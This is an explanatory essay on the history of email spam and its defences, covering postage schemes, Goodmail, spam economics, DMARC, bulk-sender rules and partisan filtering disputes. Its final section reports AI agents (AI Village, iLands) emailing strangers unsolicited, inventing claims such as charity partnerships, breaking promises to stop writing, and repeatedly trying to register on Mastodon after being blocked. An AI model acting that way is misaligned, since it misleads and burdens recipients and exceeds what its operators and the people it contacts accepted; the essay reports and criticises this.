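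The bond scheme would have given recipients more power than any other scheme from this decade, since each of them would set their own terms, but it never came into wide use. Loder and colleagues admit that recipients have a reason to keep deposits even for mail they liked. Anyone who demanded bonds before most senders could pay them would have lost mail. The scheme also needed a payment system that could handle tiny sums between strangers worldwide at almost no cost, and a spammer who hijacked a computer might have spent its owner's money. In 2003, Taughannock Networks had concluded that nobody had devised a workable form of email postage, and doubted that anyone would.

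### Goodmail and paid delivery

In early 2006 AOL and Yahoo announced that they would charge for some bulk mail through a company called Goodmail. Approved senders paid between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message, and their mail skipped the usual filters and arrived with a mark showing that it was genuine. Goodmail shared the money with AOL and Yahoo but not with the people who received the mail.

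EFF and MoveOn, which had complained about lost political mail two years earlier, organised a protest with many other groups and called the fee an email tax. Their main objection was that a receiver selling reliable delivery earns more if ordinary delivery is unreliable, so it has less reason to fix its filters for charities and hobbyists who can't pay. AOL replied that it would treat ordinary mail as before, and it offered non-profit groups a free alternative. In April its servers rejected messages containing the address of the protesters' website, and AOL blamed a software fault.

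More large American internet providers signed up with Goodmail in 2007. Paul Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, argued that a good reputation system made Goodmail's fee pointless, since Gmail already delivered eBay's mail reliably for free. A reader objected that this worked only for domains with authentication, and few had it yet. Later events fit Buchheit's view. As reputation systems improved, careful senders could get their mail delivered without paying, and Goodmail closed in early 2011. The protest probably damaged Goodmail too, but receivers kept using it for years afterwards.

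### What spam earned

These schemes relied on guesses about how many people buy from spam. Graham put the response at 15 per million messages at best, and Laurie and Clayton put it at about 30 per million. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues measured the rate. They took control of part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in its messages to lead to a copy of an online pharmacy. The copy recorded attempts to buy but took no money. Over 26 days, about 350 million messages produced 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million messages, worth roughly $2,700 in total.

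Hiring somebody to send those messages at 0.005 cents each would have cost $17,500, so the campaign could make money only for someone who sent it from computers they had hijacked themselves. Graham had hoped that filters would make spam so unprofitable that people stopped sending it. Receivers' servers rejected about three-quarters of this campaign's messages, and by then ordinary businesses could hardly have profited from bulk mail to strangers. But criminals, whose costs were close to zero, kept sending spam.

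The result also shows that Laurie and Clayton were much too pessimistic about proof-of-work against spammers who buy their own machines. Each message in the Storm campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent. On a computer that cost $1 a day to run, a puzzle of less than one second would have cost as much as the message earned. Their calculation still holds for hijacked machines, such as those that made up Storm.

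Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost society about 100 times what it earned, compared with 7 to 30 times for car theft. By that estimate, nobody would lose much if spam stopped. The low earnings also suggest that a small extra cost could put many spammers out of business, if someone could find one they could not pass on to the owners of hijacked computers.

### Pressure on the banks

Kirill Levchenko and colleagues looked for such a cost in *Click Trajectories* (2011). A spammer who sells pills needs a domain name, a web server, a supplier and a bank that accepts card payments. The researchers followed links from three months of spam for medicines, copied luxury goods and pirated software, and bought more than a hundred items to see who handled the money. Three banks processed the payments for 95% of the goods advertised in that spam.

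A spammer who lost a domain name could buy another within minutes for a few dollars. A new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would deal with such sellers. In Friedman and Resnick's model, such an account is an expensive pseudonym. The researchers suggested that banks in the buyers' own countries could refuse these payments, which would cut off the money however many messages got through.

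An earlier case shows why the choice of intermediary matters. In November 2008, the internet providers of McColo, a Californian hosting firm, disconnected it after the journalist Brian Krebs asked them about its criminal customers. Spammers had been using McColo's machines to control several networks of hijacked computers. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once, which no filter had achieved, but it recovered within months because the spammers found other hosts.

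Spammers found banks harder to replace. *Priceless* (2012), by Damon McCoy and colleagues, followed what happened when brand owners complained to Visa and MasterCard about accounts used to sell counterfeit goods. The card networks pressed the banks, the banks closed accounts, and some sellers had to stop taking cards or shut down. This worked only against spam that sells something by card, not against messages that steal passwords or spread rumours about share prices.

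Action through the card networks also depended on someone with standing to complain. A drug company or software maker whose trademark a seller had copied could use the networks' rules against counterfeits. Spam recipients had no such rule, even though they bore most of the cost of spam.

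## Rules set by the largest mailbox providers, 2012 to 2026

When the FTC rejected a Do Not Email registry in 2004, it said that email authentication had to come first. The mail industry developed that authentication, and in January 2012 a group of companies including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal published DMARC, which builds on two older methods, SPF and DKIM. The largest mailbox providers now require bulk senders to use all three, and Google and Yahoo also set a limit on spam complaints.

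### One message through SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Suppose that Smith, at bar.example, writes to Jones, at foo.example, and that Bar's server connects from 192.0.2.44.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the connecting machine. Foo's server takes the domain in the envelope's return address, bar.example, and looks it up in the DNS. Bar's record there lists 192.0.2.44 as the only machine allowed to send mail with a bar.example return address. The connecting machine has that IP address, so SPF passes.

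DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks the message itself. Before sending it, Bar's server computes a short code from the text and certain header lines, such as From and Subject. It signs the code with a secret key and attaches the signature and the name bar.example. Foo's server gets the matching public key from Bar's DNS records and verifies the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts in transit. Some AI agents now sign their requests to websites similarly.

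A forger can pass both checks because neither requires the domain it checks to match the one in the From line that Jones reads. Someone who owns crook.example can use that domain in the return address and the signature and still write "From: smith@bar.example".

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap. Foo's server checks whether SPF or DKIM passed for the domain in the From line, or for a related one such as mail.bar.example. Engineers call this match alignment. If neither check passes with alignment, Foo's server looks up what Bar wants done with such mail. Bar can ask receivers to do nothing special, to treat the message as suspicious or to reject it. It can also ask for reports that show who is sending mail in its name.

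Foo does not have to do what Bar asks. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), describes Bar's policy as a "preference" that receivers can use when deciding how to handle a message.

A pass proves that the domain bar.example is responsible for the message, but not that Bar is honest or that Jones wants to hear from it. A spammer can register bar-offers.example for a few dollars and pass all three checks the same day. Authentication is still useful against that spammer because it lets the receiver link complaints to the domain name.

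### What forwarding breaks

Suppose Jones now reads mail at Gmail, and Foo's server forwards everything there. The message reaches Gmail from Foo's machine but has Bar's return address, so SPF fails. If Foo substitutes its own return address, SPF passes for foo.example, but that domain doesn't match the From line. DMARC then depends on the DKIM signature, which stays valid if Foo forwards the message unchanged.

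Mailing lists usually add their name to the subject line or unsubscribe instructions to the end of the message, which breaks the signature. If Bar has asked receivers to reject mail that fails authentication, Gmail may refuse a message that Smith really wrote and sent to a list Jones subscribed to.

In April 2014, Yahoo asked receivers to reject any mail from yahoo.com addresses that failed DMARC, to stop spammers from forging its users' addresses. Messages that Yahoo users posted to mailing lists began to bounce in large numbers, and some lists automatically dropped the subscribers whose mail had bounced. Yahoo's policy covered only its own domain, but because of it, many lists run by others now replace the author's address in the From line with their own.

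A later protocol called ARC lets each forwarder record and sign the authentication results for a message when it arrives. The final receiver must still decide whether to trust the forwarder, which is easier when the forwarding server belongs to a large company than when it belongs to a school.

DMARC became a formal standard on 20 May 2026, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the email standards, replaced the 2015 informational memo with RFC 9989. IETF's record for *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* gives its status as Proposed Standard, the first level of the standards track. A DMARC pass proves the same thing under both versions. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), receivers now work out which domains belong together by searching the DNS level by level, so they no longer need an outside list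 of public suffixes, such as co.uk. Domain owners can also set a policy for subdomains that don't exist, which forgers sometimes invent.

### The bulk-sender rules

Google and Yahoo introduced their rules in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. The table compares them with the CAN-SPAM Act.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft | CAN-SPAM Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | Senders of "a significant volume" | Domains that send over 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services | Anyone who sends even one commercial message |
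| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | None, but headers must be truthful |
| How to unsubscribe | One click, for marketing and subscribed mail | One click | A visible, working link | A working link or return address |
| Time allowed to stop | 48 hours | Two days | Not specified | Ten business days |
| Complaint limit | 0.3% | 0.3% | No published figure | None |

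Google requires the From line to match the domain from either SPF or DKIM. Microsoft also requires both checks to pass, according to its page *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*. A forwarded message with an intact DKIM signature can therefore meet Google's rule and fail Microsoft's. The email company GMass points out that Yahoo never states how many messages make someone a bulk sender.

One-click unsubscribing lets recipients leave a mailing list without visiting the sender's website. The sender puts a web address in a hidden header, and Gmail shows an unsubscribe button beside the sender's name. When the recipient clicks it, Gmail sends the request to that address. The recipient doesn't have to find a link in small print, log in or explain why they are leaving. According to the sending platform Mailgun, Microsoft has not explicitly required one-click unsubscribing.

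### Fifteen complaints in 5,000

The 0.3% limit applies to the complaint rate, which Google calls the spam rate. For a sender of 5,000 messages, 0.3% is 15 complaints. Google advises senders to stay below 0.1%, which is five complaints. The other 4,985 recipients may be content with the mail, but Gmail has no button they could use to offset the 15 complaints.

The limit is harder on small bulk senders than on large ones. If 0.2% of a newsletter's readers complain on average, a list of 5,000 will produce an average of 10 complaints per issue. Assuming people complain independently of one another, about one issue in twelve will draw 15 or more by chance. A company that mails 500,000 people at the same average rate will get about 1,000 complaints and practically never 1,500. A small list is also easier to sabotage, since 15 opponents could subscribe to report it.

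According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a sender whose spam rate reaches 0.3% loses access to delivery support and "mitigations", meaning help when Gmail filters its mail wrongly. This rate alone does not stop delivery. The same penalty applies to a bulk sender that has no DMARC record or ignores unsubscribe requests. Technical faults, such as a missing DNS record or an unencrypted connection, can cause Gmail to refuse mail outright. Complaints also lower a sender's reputation, so mail from one that keeps exceeding the limit will probably go to the spam folder anyway. The sender's spam rate may then fall, because people can't report mail they don't see.

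Enforcement has become harsher while the rules have stayed the same. *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026) reports that Gmail has stepped up temporary and permanent rejections since November 2025. Microsoft's position is less clear. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still tells large senders that mail that fails the requirements will go to the junk folder first and may be rejected later. *What are the Microsoft Outlook sender requirements?*, a guide by a company that sells DNS checks, reports that Microsoft dropped that stage before the rules took effect and rejected such mail from the first day, so senders would be wise to plan for rejection.

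When Google announced the rules in October 2023, it said that an earlier, looser authentication requirement had reduced the unauthenticated mail reaching Gmail users by 75%. It later reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. These are large changes in how people send mail, but they are a poor measure of how much unwanted mail arrives, because a spammer who adds the right DNS records is no longer counted, even if they send just as much.

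### Stricter than the law

Gmail gives bulk senders two days to honour an unsubscribe request, while the CAN-SPAM Act allows ten business days. The providers' rules also cover non-commercial mail. A church that emails a prayer invitation to a million addresses must authenticate the message and keep its spam complaint rate under 0.3%, although the Act does not cover such mail.

The largest difference is over permission. Congress let companies write to strangers until told to stop, whereas Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* tells senders to make sure that recipients explicitly opt in. Spamhaus' *Sender Guidelines* require confirmed opt-in, in which new subscribers must click a link in a first message before getting any more. Opt-in has thus partly returned as private policy, 20 years after Congress overrode California's law. But Google cannot check senders' sign-up records for every mailing,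 so in practice it relies on complaints, and an unsolicited mailing that hardly anyone reports can still meet the 0.3% limit.

The Act has some advantages for senders over mailbox providers' rules. An accused company gets a hearing and can see the evidence, and the rule doesn't change between the mailing and the trial. A mailbox provider can refuse a million messages in an afternoon and seldom has to justify the decision, because Congress gave it immunity in 1996.

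### Concentration and the small server

A company's rules for its own mailboxes matter this much only when it has a great many of them. Google counted 1.5 billion Gmail users in 2018. Google and Microsoft also run mail for other organisations under those organisations' own domain names. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu et al., 2021) traced which companies handled mail for large samples of domains and found that a handful of providers had a dominant share, which had grown over the previous four years. Li and colleagues' figures on domains hosted at Microsoft are consistent with this finding.

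The bulk-sender rules formally protect only consumer mailboxes. But when a business sets up DMARC to reach Gmail, the setup covers its mail to every recipient, so the largest providers' requirements become the minimum for the whole email system.

People who run their own mail servers say that large providers reject their mail without giving a reason or a way to appeal. Carlos Fenollosa, an engineer who had hosted his own email since 1999, gave up in 2022. He had moved to a rented server because most providers blocked the address ranges of home connections, but his mail still often failed to arrive. He concluded that email had become an oligopoly in which nobody could set up a new server on equal terms with the large providers.

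Refused senders sometimes get a reason, though it may not help much. Microsoft cites failed authentication in its rejection code and accepts support tickets. In 2025, a sender commented under *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, Microsoft's announcement of its rules, that Outlook had blocked its "business-critical" mail although SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed. Another user, apparently not a Microsoft employee, suggested that the domains might not be aligned. Sometimes the receiver is at fault. Microsoft posted a notice on its support site that a problem might be causing it to reject mail from certain network addresses at higher rates.

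A sender whose mail goes to the spam folder gets no error code, and Google now tells senders less about their standing. *Goodbye reputation charts* (Gurley, 2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 Google retired the charts that showed senders its ratings of their domains and network addresses. Senders can still see their spam rate and delivery errors.

Since November 2026, Spamhaus has been phasing in stricter technical requirements for servers of every size. The name a server gives in its EHLO command must resolve to its network address, and a reverse lookup of that address must return a valid name. A competent hobbyist can set up the EHLO name in minutes, but the reverse lookup depends on the internet provider, and a home provider may refuse to arrange it.

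These complaints come from people who had trouble, so they can't show how often a well-run small server is refused. But they fit what is known about reputation systems. A server that sends 20 messages a week never builds much of a record, so to a receiver it looks like one that a spammer has just rented.

### The providers' security case

Receivers have strong reasons to be suspicious of incoming mail. Google said in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) that it blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. Phishing messages imitate a bank or a colleague to steal passwords. Nobody outside Google can check the 99.9% figure, and it leaves out attacks that nobody detected. In 2023, Google said it blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If that was 99.9% of the total, about 15 million got through daily, and loosening the filters slightly would let through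 many more.

Explanations carry the same danger because they help spammers evade the filters, as Judge Zagel noted in e360's suit against Comcast. If appeals are free, spammers will also appeal every time. TechFreedom, an American policy group that supported Google in court, argued that courts are not equipped to second-guess filters that rely on probabilities and change constantly.

This is a good argument for requiring authentication, which takes an honest operator a few hours. It is a weaker argument for giving authenticated senders no notice, particularly when the recipient wants the mail. In a discussion on NANOG (2025), a mailing list for network operators, a Gmail user complained that list messages and replies from businesses kept landing in spam while real phishing reached the inbox. The user wanted to switch the filter off and sort the mail by hand, but could not.

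### Campaign mail in the 2020 election

Political campaigns had complained about filtering for years, and unlike hobbyists they had money, lawyers and allies in government. Their dispute with Google has therefore produced better evidence than most such disputes.

Iqbal, Khan and colleagues at North Carolina State University tested the spam filters of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo during the 2020 American election (*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, 2022). They created 102 new accounts, 34 with each service, and signed them up to the mailing lists of both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. They then analysed 318,108 messages from July to November.

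They left 66 of the accounts alone and imitated users in the other 36. They opened every message in some accounts, moved everything in the inbox to the spam folder in some, and moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox in some. They made these moves every five days, five times in all.

| Account | Democrats' mail sent to spam | Republicans' mail sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook, left alone | 95.8% | 75.4% |
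| Gmail, left alone | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Gmail, after moving inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Gmail, after moving spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Yahoo, like Outlook, sent a larger share of Democrats' campaign email to spam than of Republicans', by 14.2 percentage points. Opening messages made almost no difference at any of the three services. Moving messages out of the spam folder nearly stopped Gmail from filtering campaign mail, but Outlook still filtered most of it, with reductions of only about 5 points for Democrats and 8 for Republicans. The account holder's supposed age, sex and ethnicity had no effect.

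The researchers then tested whether the gap arose because the parties wrote different kinds of email. They paired Republican and Democratic messages with similar length, punctuation, number of links and other features, and separately paired messages on similar topics. The gap at Gmail shrank for some topics but stayed above 40 points.

This rules out some explanations based on the text, but not the senders' histories, which matter more than the text in a reputation system. Iqbal and colleagues dismissed the sending machine as an explanation because over 80% of each party's mail came through four large sending platforms. But Gmail has scored senders by domain since at least 2006, so two campaigns that share a platform can have very different records. The researchers did not know how many other people had reported each campaign, or whether it had bought addresses. They acknowledged that the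 filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam, and wrote that they had no reason to believe the companies had set out to influence the election.

The study shows a large difference in treatment but not what caused it. A deliberate plot seems unlikely, because two other filters leaned the opposite way. For recipients, the Outlook result is as troubling as the Gmail one. Every account had signed up for this mail, yet Outlook sent at least three-quarters of it to spam for both parties' supporters, and its filtering hardly changed when they objected. Gmail's filtering did change, but only for people who looked in the spam folder, and few people do.

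### The Republican National Committee's suit

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent the RNC's emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. In January 2023, the Federal Election Commission rejected a complaint that the filtering was an illegal gift to the Democrats.

In August 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed *Republican National Committee v. Google, Inc* (2023). Judge Daniel Calabretta called the claim of bad faith "pure speculation". The court also held that a provider can filter marketing emails as "objectionable" under section 230, in a passage quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

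The RNC tried again with more detail, saying that the diversions had stopped once it sued, that it had been writing to people who had recently opened its mail, and that its spam rate was within the suggested limits by Google's own figures. According to Eric Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, the judge this time rejected Google's immunity defence, which Goldman thinks was a mistake, but found that the RNC still had no valid claim.

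The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in January 2026, in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The RNC had argued that Google was a common carrier, a business such as a railway that must serve everybody. The judges called this an "imperfect fit" for email. Even if Google were a carrier, they reasoned, filtering is a service it provides to its users, and the RNC was not one of them. They also declined to hold that Google owed senders a duty of care, because that could discourage useful filtering. The RNC could not get an injunction either, since by its own account the diversions had ended in 2022.

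The ruling is unpublished, so it sets no precedent. Goldman expected the RNC to turn to the Supreme Court, but press reports in August 2026 still described the case as dismissed. The reasoning leaves room for a claim by a Gmail user who has missed wanted mail, because such a user, unlike the RNC, has a relationship with Google. The judges did not consider what that user could claim. The user would still have to prove a loss, which for most people would be as hard as it was for the victims of the early blocklists.

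### WinRed and the FTC chairman's letter

A second dispute began in the summer of 2025. Gmail was putting red warning banners on messages that linked to WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform, while consultants working for Republicans reported that links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue, did not trigger them. On 28 August the FTC's chairman wrote to the head of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), warned that partisan filtering could be an unfair or deceptive practice, since consumers expect to hear from the candidates they choose, and that it could lead to an investigation. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted that he was not announcing one.

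Ferguson relied on press reports and Republican complaints, not his own measurements. Krebs on Security (2025), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported data from Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that runs spamtraps. The company said WinRed's mail hit its traps far more often than ActBlue's, and its graph showed a nearly fourfold increase for WinRed in the last week of July. The head of SURBL, a Dutch blocklist of domains, had seen the same pattern. Many of SURBL's trap domains appear publicly only in domain registration records, so whoever wrote to them had probably harvested or bought the addresses. He said SURBL didn't care whether mail was political or advertised pills. He recalled that when he explained the likely causes to WinRed, it replied only, "You are interfering with U.S. elections."

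WinRed's *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down* instead says that SURBL and Spamhaus had labelled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". If they listed WinRed for that reason, they broke the principle of judging mail by consent rather than content. The spam-trap hits are a simpler explanation, though this evidence would be stronger if Koli-Lõks had reported hits per message sent, because a platform that sends more mail will hit more traps. WinRed also says that Gmail kept filtering Republican mail after staff had repeatedly moved it to the inbox. The North Carolina State study, which WinRed cites on the same page, found the opposite.

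SURBL agreed on 20 August to remove WinRed, according to a New York Post story copied on Alex Horton Blog (2025), and Google confirmed that it had stopped using SURBL's data, though accounts differ on whether it did so in August or September. Defenders of blocklists had always said that receivers could drop a bad list. But Google, the largest receiver, dropped SURBL during a political dispute, and emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire* argues that SURBL had done its job properly.

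In July 2026, the economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimated that two periods of heavy filtering in 2025 cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports that first-time gifts through WinRed fell by 83% in the first period, which affected only Outlook, and by 75% across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo in the second. The total is $823 per missing donation, which seems high for a first online gift unless it includes later gifts from the same people. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* blames Gmail alone, but the article makes a fair point that the trap evidence does not refute. Even if the filters were right, a few companies hold this power and answer to hardly anyone for it.

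The FTC would have trouble building a case on its warning letter to Alphabet. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Google could answer that users can move a message out of spam with one click, that the sender's later messages then get through, and that filtering protects everyone from fraud. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, wrote that the First Amendment bars the government from policing filtering decisions at all. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Federal Trade Commission issued warning letter to Alphabet*, records only the letter, and the agency had apparently taken no further public step by December 2026.

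### Google's programme for political senders

After winning in court, Google gave campaigns much of what they had wanted. It had piloted the Gmail Verified Sender Program for political mail from September 2022 to January 2023. On 17 August 2026 it quietly announced a permanent version, which began on 8 September, eight weeks before the midterm elections.

According to Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, a committee must be registered with an election authority and pass identity checks by Campaign Verify, a non-profit organisation, to qualify for Google's program. It must also keep its complaint rate below 0.3%. Google averages this rate over 14 days, according to Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026). Averaging protects a small campaign from exceeding the limit because of a few chance complaints on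 a single day, which can happen to an ordinary newsletter.

The benefit to a verified campaign is uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes a way to bypass the spam filter more easily. Mailgun found that Google never states the benefit, but that a suspended sender goes back to "standard" filtering, so verified senders who aren't suspended must be getting something other than standard filtering.

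Townhall's *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* (2026) quotes an earlier statement from Google that its filters "apply equally to all senders, regardless of political ideology". The programme departs from this by treating some senders differently, though it treats the parties alike. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, called it a "VIP lane" that would flood users with unwanted appeals. Google replied that users remain in control of their inboxes. Users can still report each campaign or unsubscribe from it once its mail has arrived.

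Like DMARC, Campaign Verify's check establishes who is sending the email, a limit that CaptainDNS points out in the title of *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails*. A committee can pass even if it bought its mailing list. If Gmail keeps putting a parents' association's newsletter in spam, the association can't apply, no matter how many of the parents signed up for it.

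## AI agents that write to strangers, 2025 and 2026

The largest mailbox providers wrote their rules for organisations that send thousands of messages a day. On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent with an ordinary Gmail mailbox emailed three well-known programmers within half an hour. One of them was so angry that the people running the agent changed its instructions. Nine months later, tens of thousands of agents on a single platform were looking for paid work, many of them by emailing strangers.

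### Thank-you notes from AI Village

Sage, an American charity, has run AI Village since April 2025. It gives each agent a computer, internet access and a Google email account, sets the group a goal and publishes what happens. At Christmas 2025, Sage set the goal "Do random acts of kindness" but did not suggest using email.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. It found Pike's address on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which reveals the author's email. It sent him six paragraphs of praise through Gmail, then checked that the count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. It had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg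 and Guido van Rossum, who designed other programming languages, and after emailing Pike it began looking for a fourth person.

Pike swore at length on Bluesky and wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. It's FOSS quotes the project's summary, which mentions complaints from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov, and gives the total as "hundreds of unsolicited emails". That number is uncertain because earlier summaries on the project's site, AI Digest, carry a warning that an AI model wrote them and that they might contain mistakes. The agent that wrote to Pike had 59 messages in its Sent folder, some of which may have been for earlier goals. With about eleven agents running, a total in the hundreds is possible.

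Agents working on earlier goals had already given the operators a warning. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that these agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up the other addresses. Bounces are a warning sign to receivers, but by December a newer model was looking up real addresses.

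The thank-you notes also fall outside the older definitions of spam. They sold nothing, so the CAN-SPAM Act did not cover them, and each was written for one person, so they would not meet Spamhaus's requirement of substantively identical content. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* proposes that email is almost certainly spam if no person decided to send it. Willison similarly objected less to the agents' mistakes than to Sage letting them write to real people without human review. emailexpert's test probably describes what offended Pike better than either older definition does, but a receiving server cannot detect whether a person decided to send an email.

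Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied to Willison that Sage had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Willison first thought it would be better to take away their email accounts. He then realised that an agent with a web browser could sign up for a free account elsewhere, so Sage would have to give it instructions anyway.

Sage later adopted a stricter rule. An agent that wants to contact a stranger must submit the recipient and the text to a person at Sage, who approves or refuses the request. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* reports that the message must offer the recipient substantial value, because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. A refusal is still an instruction, which the agent could in principle disobey. The rule puts the recipient's interest first, but Sage's staff have to judge that interest, which they can do only because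 the project is small. A company with 70,000 agents would need a very large staff to read every message.

### How iLands agents pay their way

iLands is an app from PawLogic, a start-up founded by Kaixin Tang. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), a press release from late July, describes how it works. A user creates an agent, which has a name, a lasting memory and a budget of tokens, the app's currency. Reasoning, sending messages and using tools all cost tokens. An agent that runs out goes dormant, though it keeps its memory and possessions. To avoid this, it can work for people or for other agents. According to Codega (2026), in *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module*, Tang has put the exchange rate at 1,000 tokens to the dollar.

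The agents had trouble finding customers inside the app, so they wrote to people outside it. Codega suggests they had trouble because someone who wants a task done can create an agent instead of paying for another user's.

An agent called Leo Ashford told Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, that the error page on his website repeated a myth, and offered to do this kind of checking for him. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith reported receiving more than a dozen such pitches in three days, typically asking for about $25. He was particularly insulted because he does research for a living.

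*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists other offers. One agent offered to fact-check an article for $20. Another claimed to be watching surveillance cameras exposed on the internet and offered to describe what it saw for a fee. A third offered to explain what an AI agent is, also for a fee.

Some messages were closer to begging. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture resembled a child. Yun wrote that every action drained its budget and that its listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. An agent called Valdris asked the games site Rascal to announce a Dungeons & Dragons adventure. It apparently hoped to get 2,500 tokens, or $2.50, for the adventure. Codega, a Rascal writer, read the adventure and found it lacked the information needed to play it.

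Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, began to notice the emails on 9 September. He estimated that he got about 40 within a week, some less than half an hour apart. Nearly all of them mentioned his research, and most asked for a donation or offered work for pay.

If 40 agents each sent Sebo one message, each message could look like a polite enquiry. Bulk-sender rules count messages per sender, but here the nuisance came from the number of agents that chose the same recipient. Someone who writes about AI is an obvious choice for any agent looking for people who might be interested in AI agents.

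In the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту*, Antipov (2026) says that iLands displayed more than 70,000 active agents on 16 September. If each had sent only one email a week, the platform would have sent more than 10,000 a day.

### Agents that read the rules first

Published rules stopped at least two of these pitches, if the agents' own accounts are accurate. Yun wrote that one outlet had a policy against AI-written submissions, "so I didn't pitch". Valdris recorded in its public log that it had checked the guidelines of EN World, another games site, which refuses AI-generated work. Valdris did not write to the site.

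In the CompuServe case of 1997, the judge doubted that posting a policy somewhere on a network was enough to inform strangers. Unlike the bulk mailing software of that time, an AI agent that reads a website before writing to its owner can find such a policy. A posted rule also requires no work from the recipient for each message, and it works before the first email arrives.

Two cases are very little evidence, and other agents were less cooperative. Valdris wrote to Rascal, which also refuses AI work. Antipov reports that some agents promised not to write again unless they got an answer, then repeated their offers. Agents also tried to open accounts on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, and one tried to register 19 times. When administrators blocked the attempts, agents sent them personal appeals to be let in.

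### The apology and the unsubscribe link

Tang apologised to Sebo on the social network X. He wrote that a review had found no order from the platform and no human coordination behind the emails, but that the burden on recipients was "just as real". The company had added a way to unsubscribe. It was still considering limits on how often agents could write, a way to make them stop contacting someone, and a check to keep several agents from writing to the same person.

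Tang's account of the cause does little to excuse PawLogic, even if it is true. The company had given its agents the ability to send email and a constant need for money, and the app had few customers, so the agents had reason to write to strangers without being told to.

The unsubscribe link had appeared by 14 September, according to *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026), an article by a self-identified iLands agent. Koebler confirmed the next day that recipients could opt out of one sender's emails or of all email from iLands. Only the second option is much use against 70,000 agents. That option goes further than an opt-out under the CAN-SPAM Act, but people can use it only after they get a first message.

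The order of events suggests that publicity was the main reason for the link. Smith's article appeared on 11 September, Sebo complained publicly, and the link followed within days. It is unclear whether a blocklist or mailbox provider also acted. Providers rarely announce that they have begun to filter a sender, and people whose provider diverted the pitches would have had no reason to complain. Filters were not stopping every pitch, since Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, received three more within a few hours on 15 September.

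Publicity works best for people who have an audience. Pike, Smith and Sebo could each get an operator's attention with a public post, but a lawyer or small shop owner who got the same emails would probably have had to wait for somebody better known to complain.

### Why older defences miss this mail

iLands was an easy target as agent mail goes. All the pitches Smith received came from one domain, iLands.app, so his provider could have refused them with a single rule. Many of the emails to Tangermann's outlet even identified the sender as an AI agent in the subject line, which would let recipients filter them without any help from the provider.

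Filtering on that disclosure penalizes agents that are honest about what they are, and blocking everything labelled "AI agent" would discourage them from identifying themselves. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier published an email from a self-described autonomous agent. A reader wondered in the comments how people could encourage agents to keep identifying themselves.

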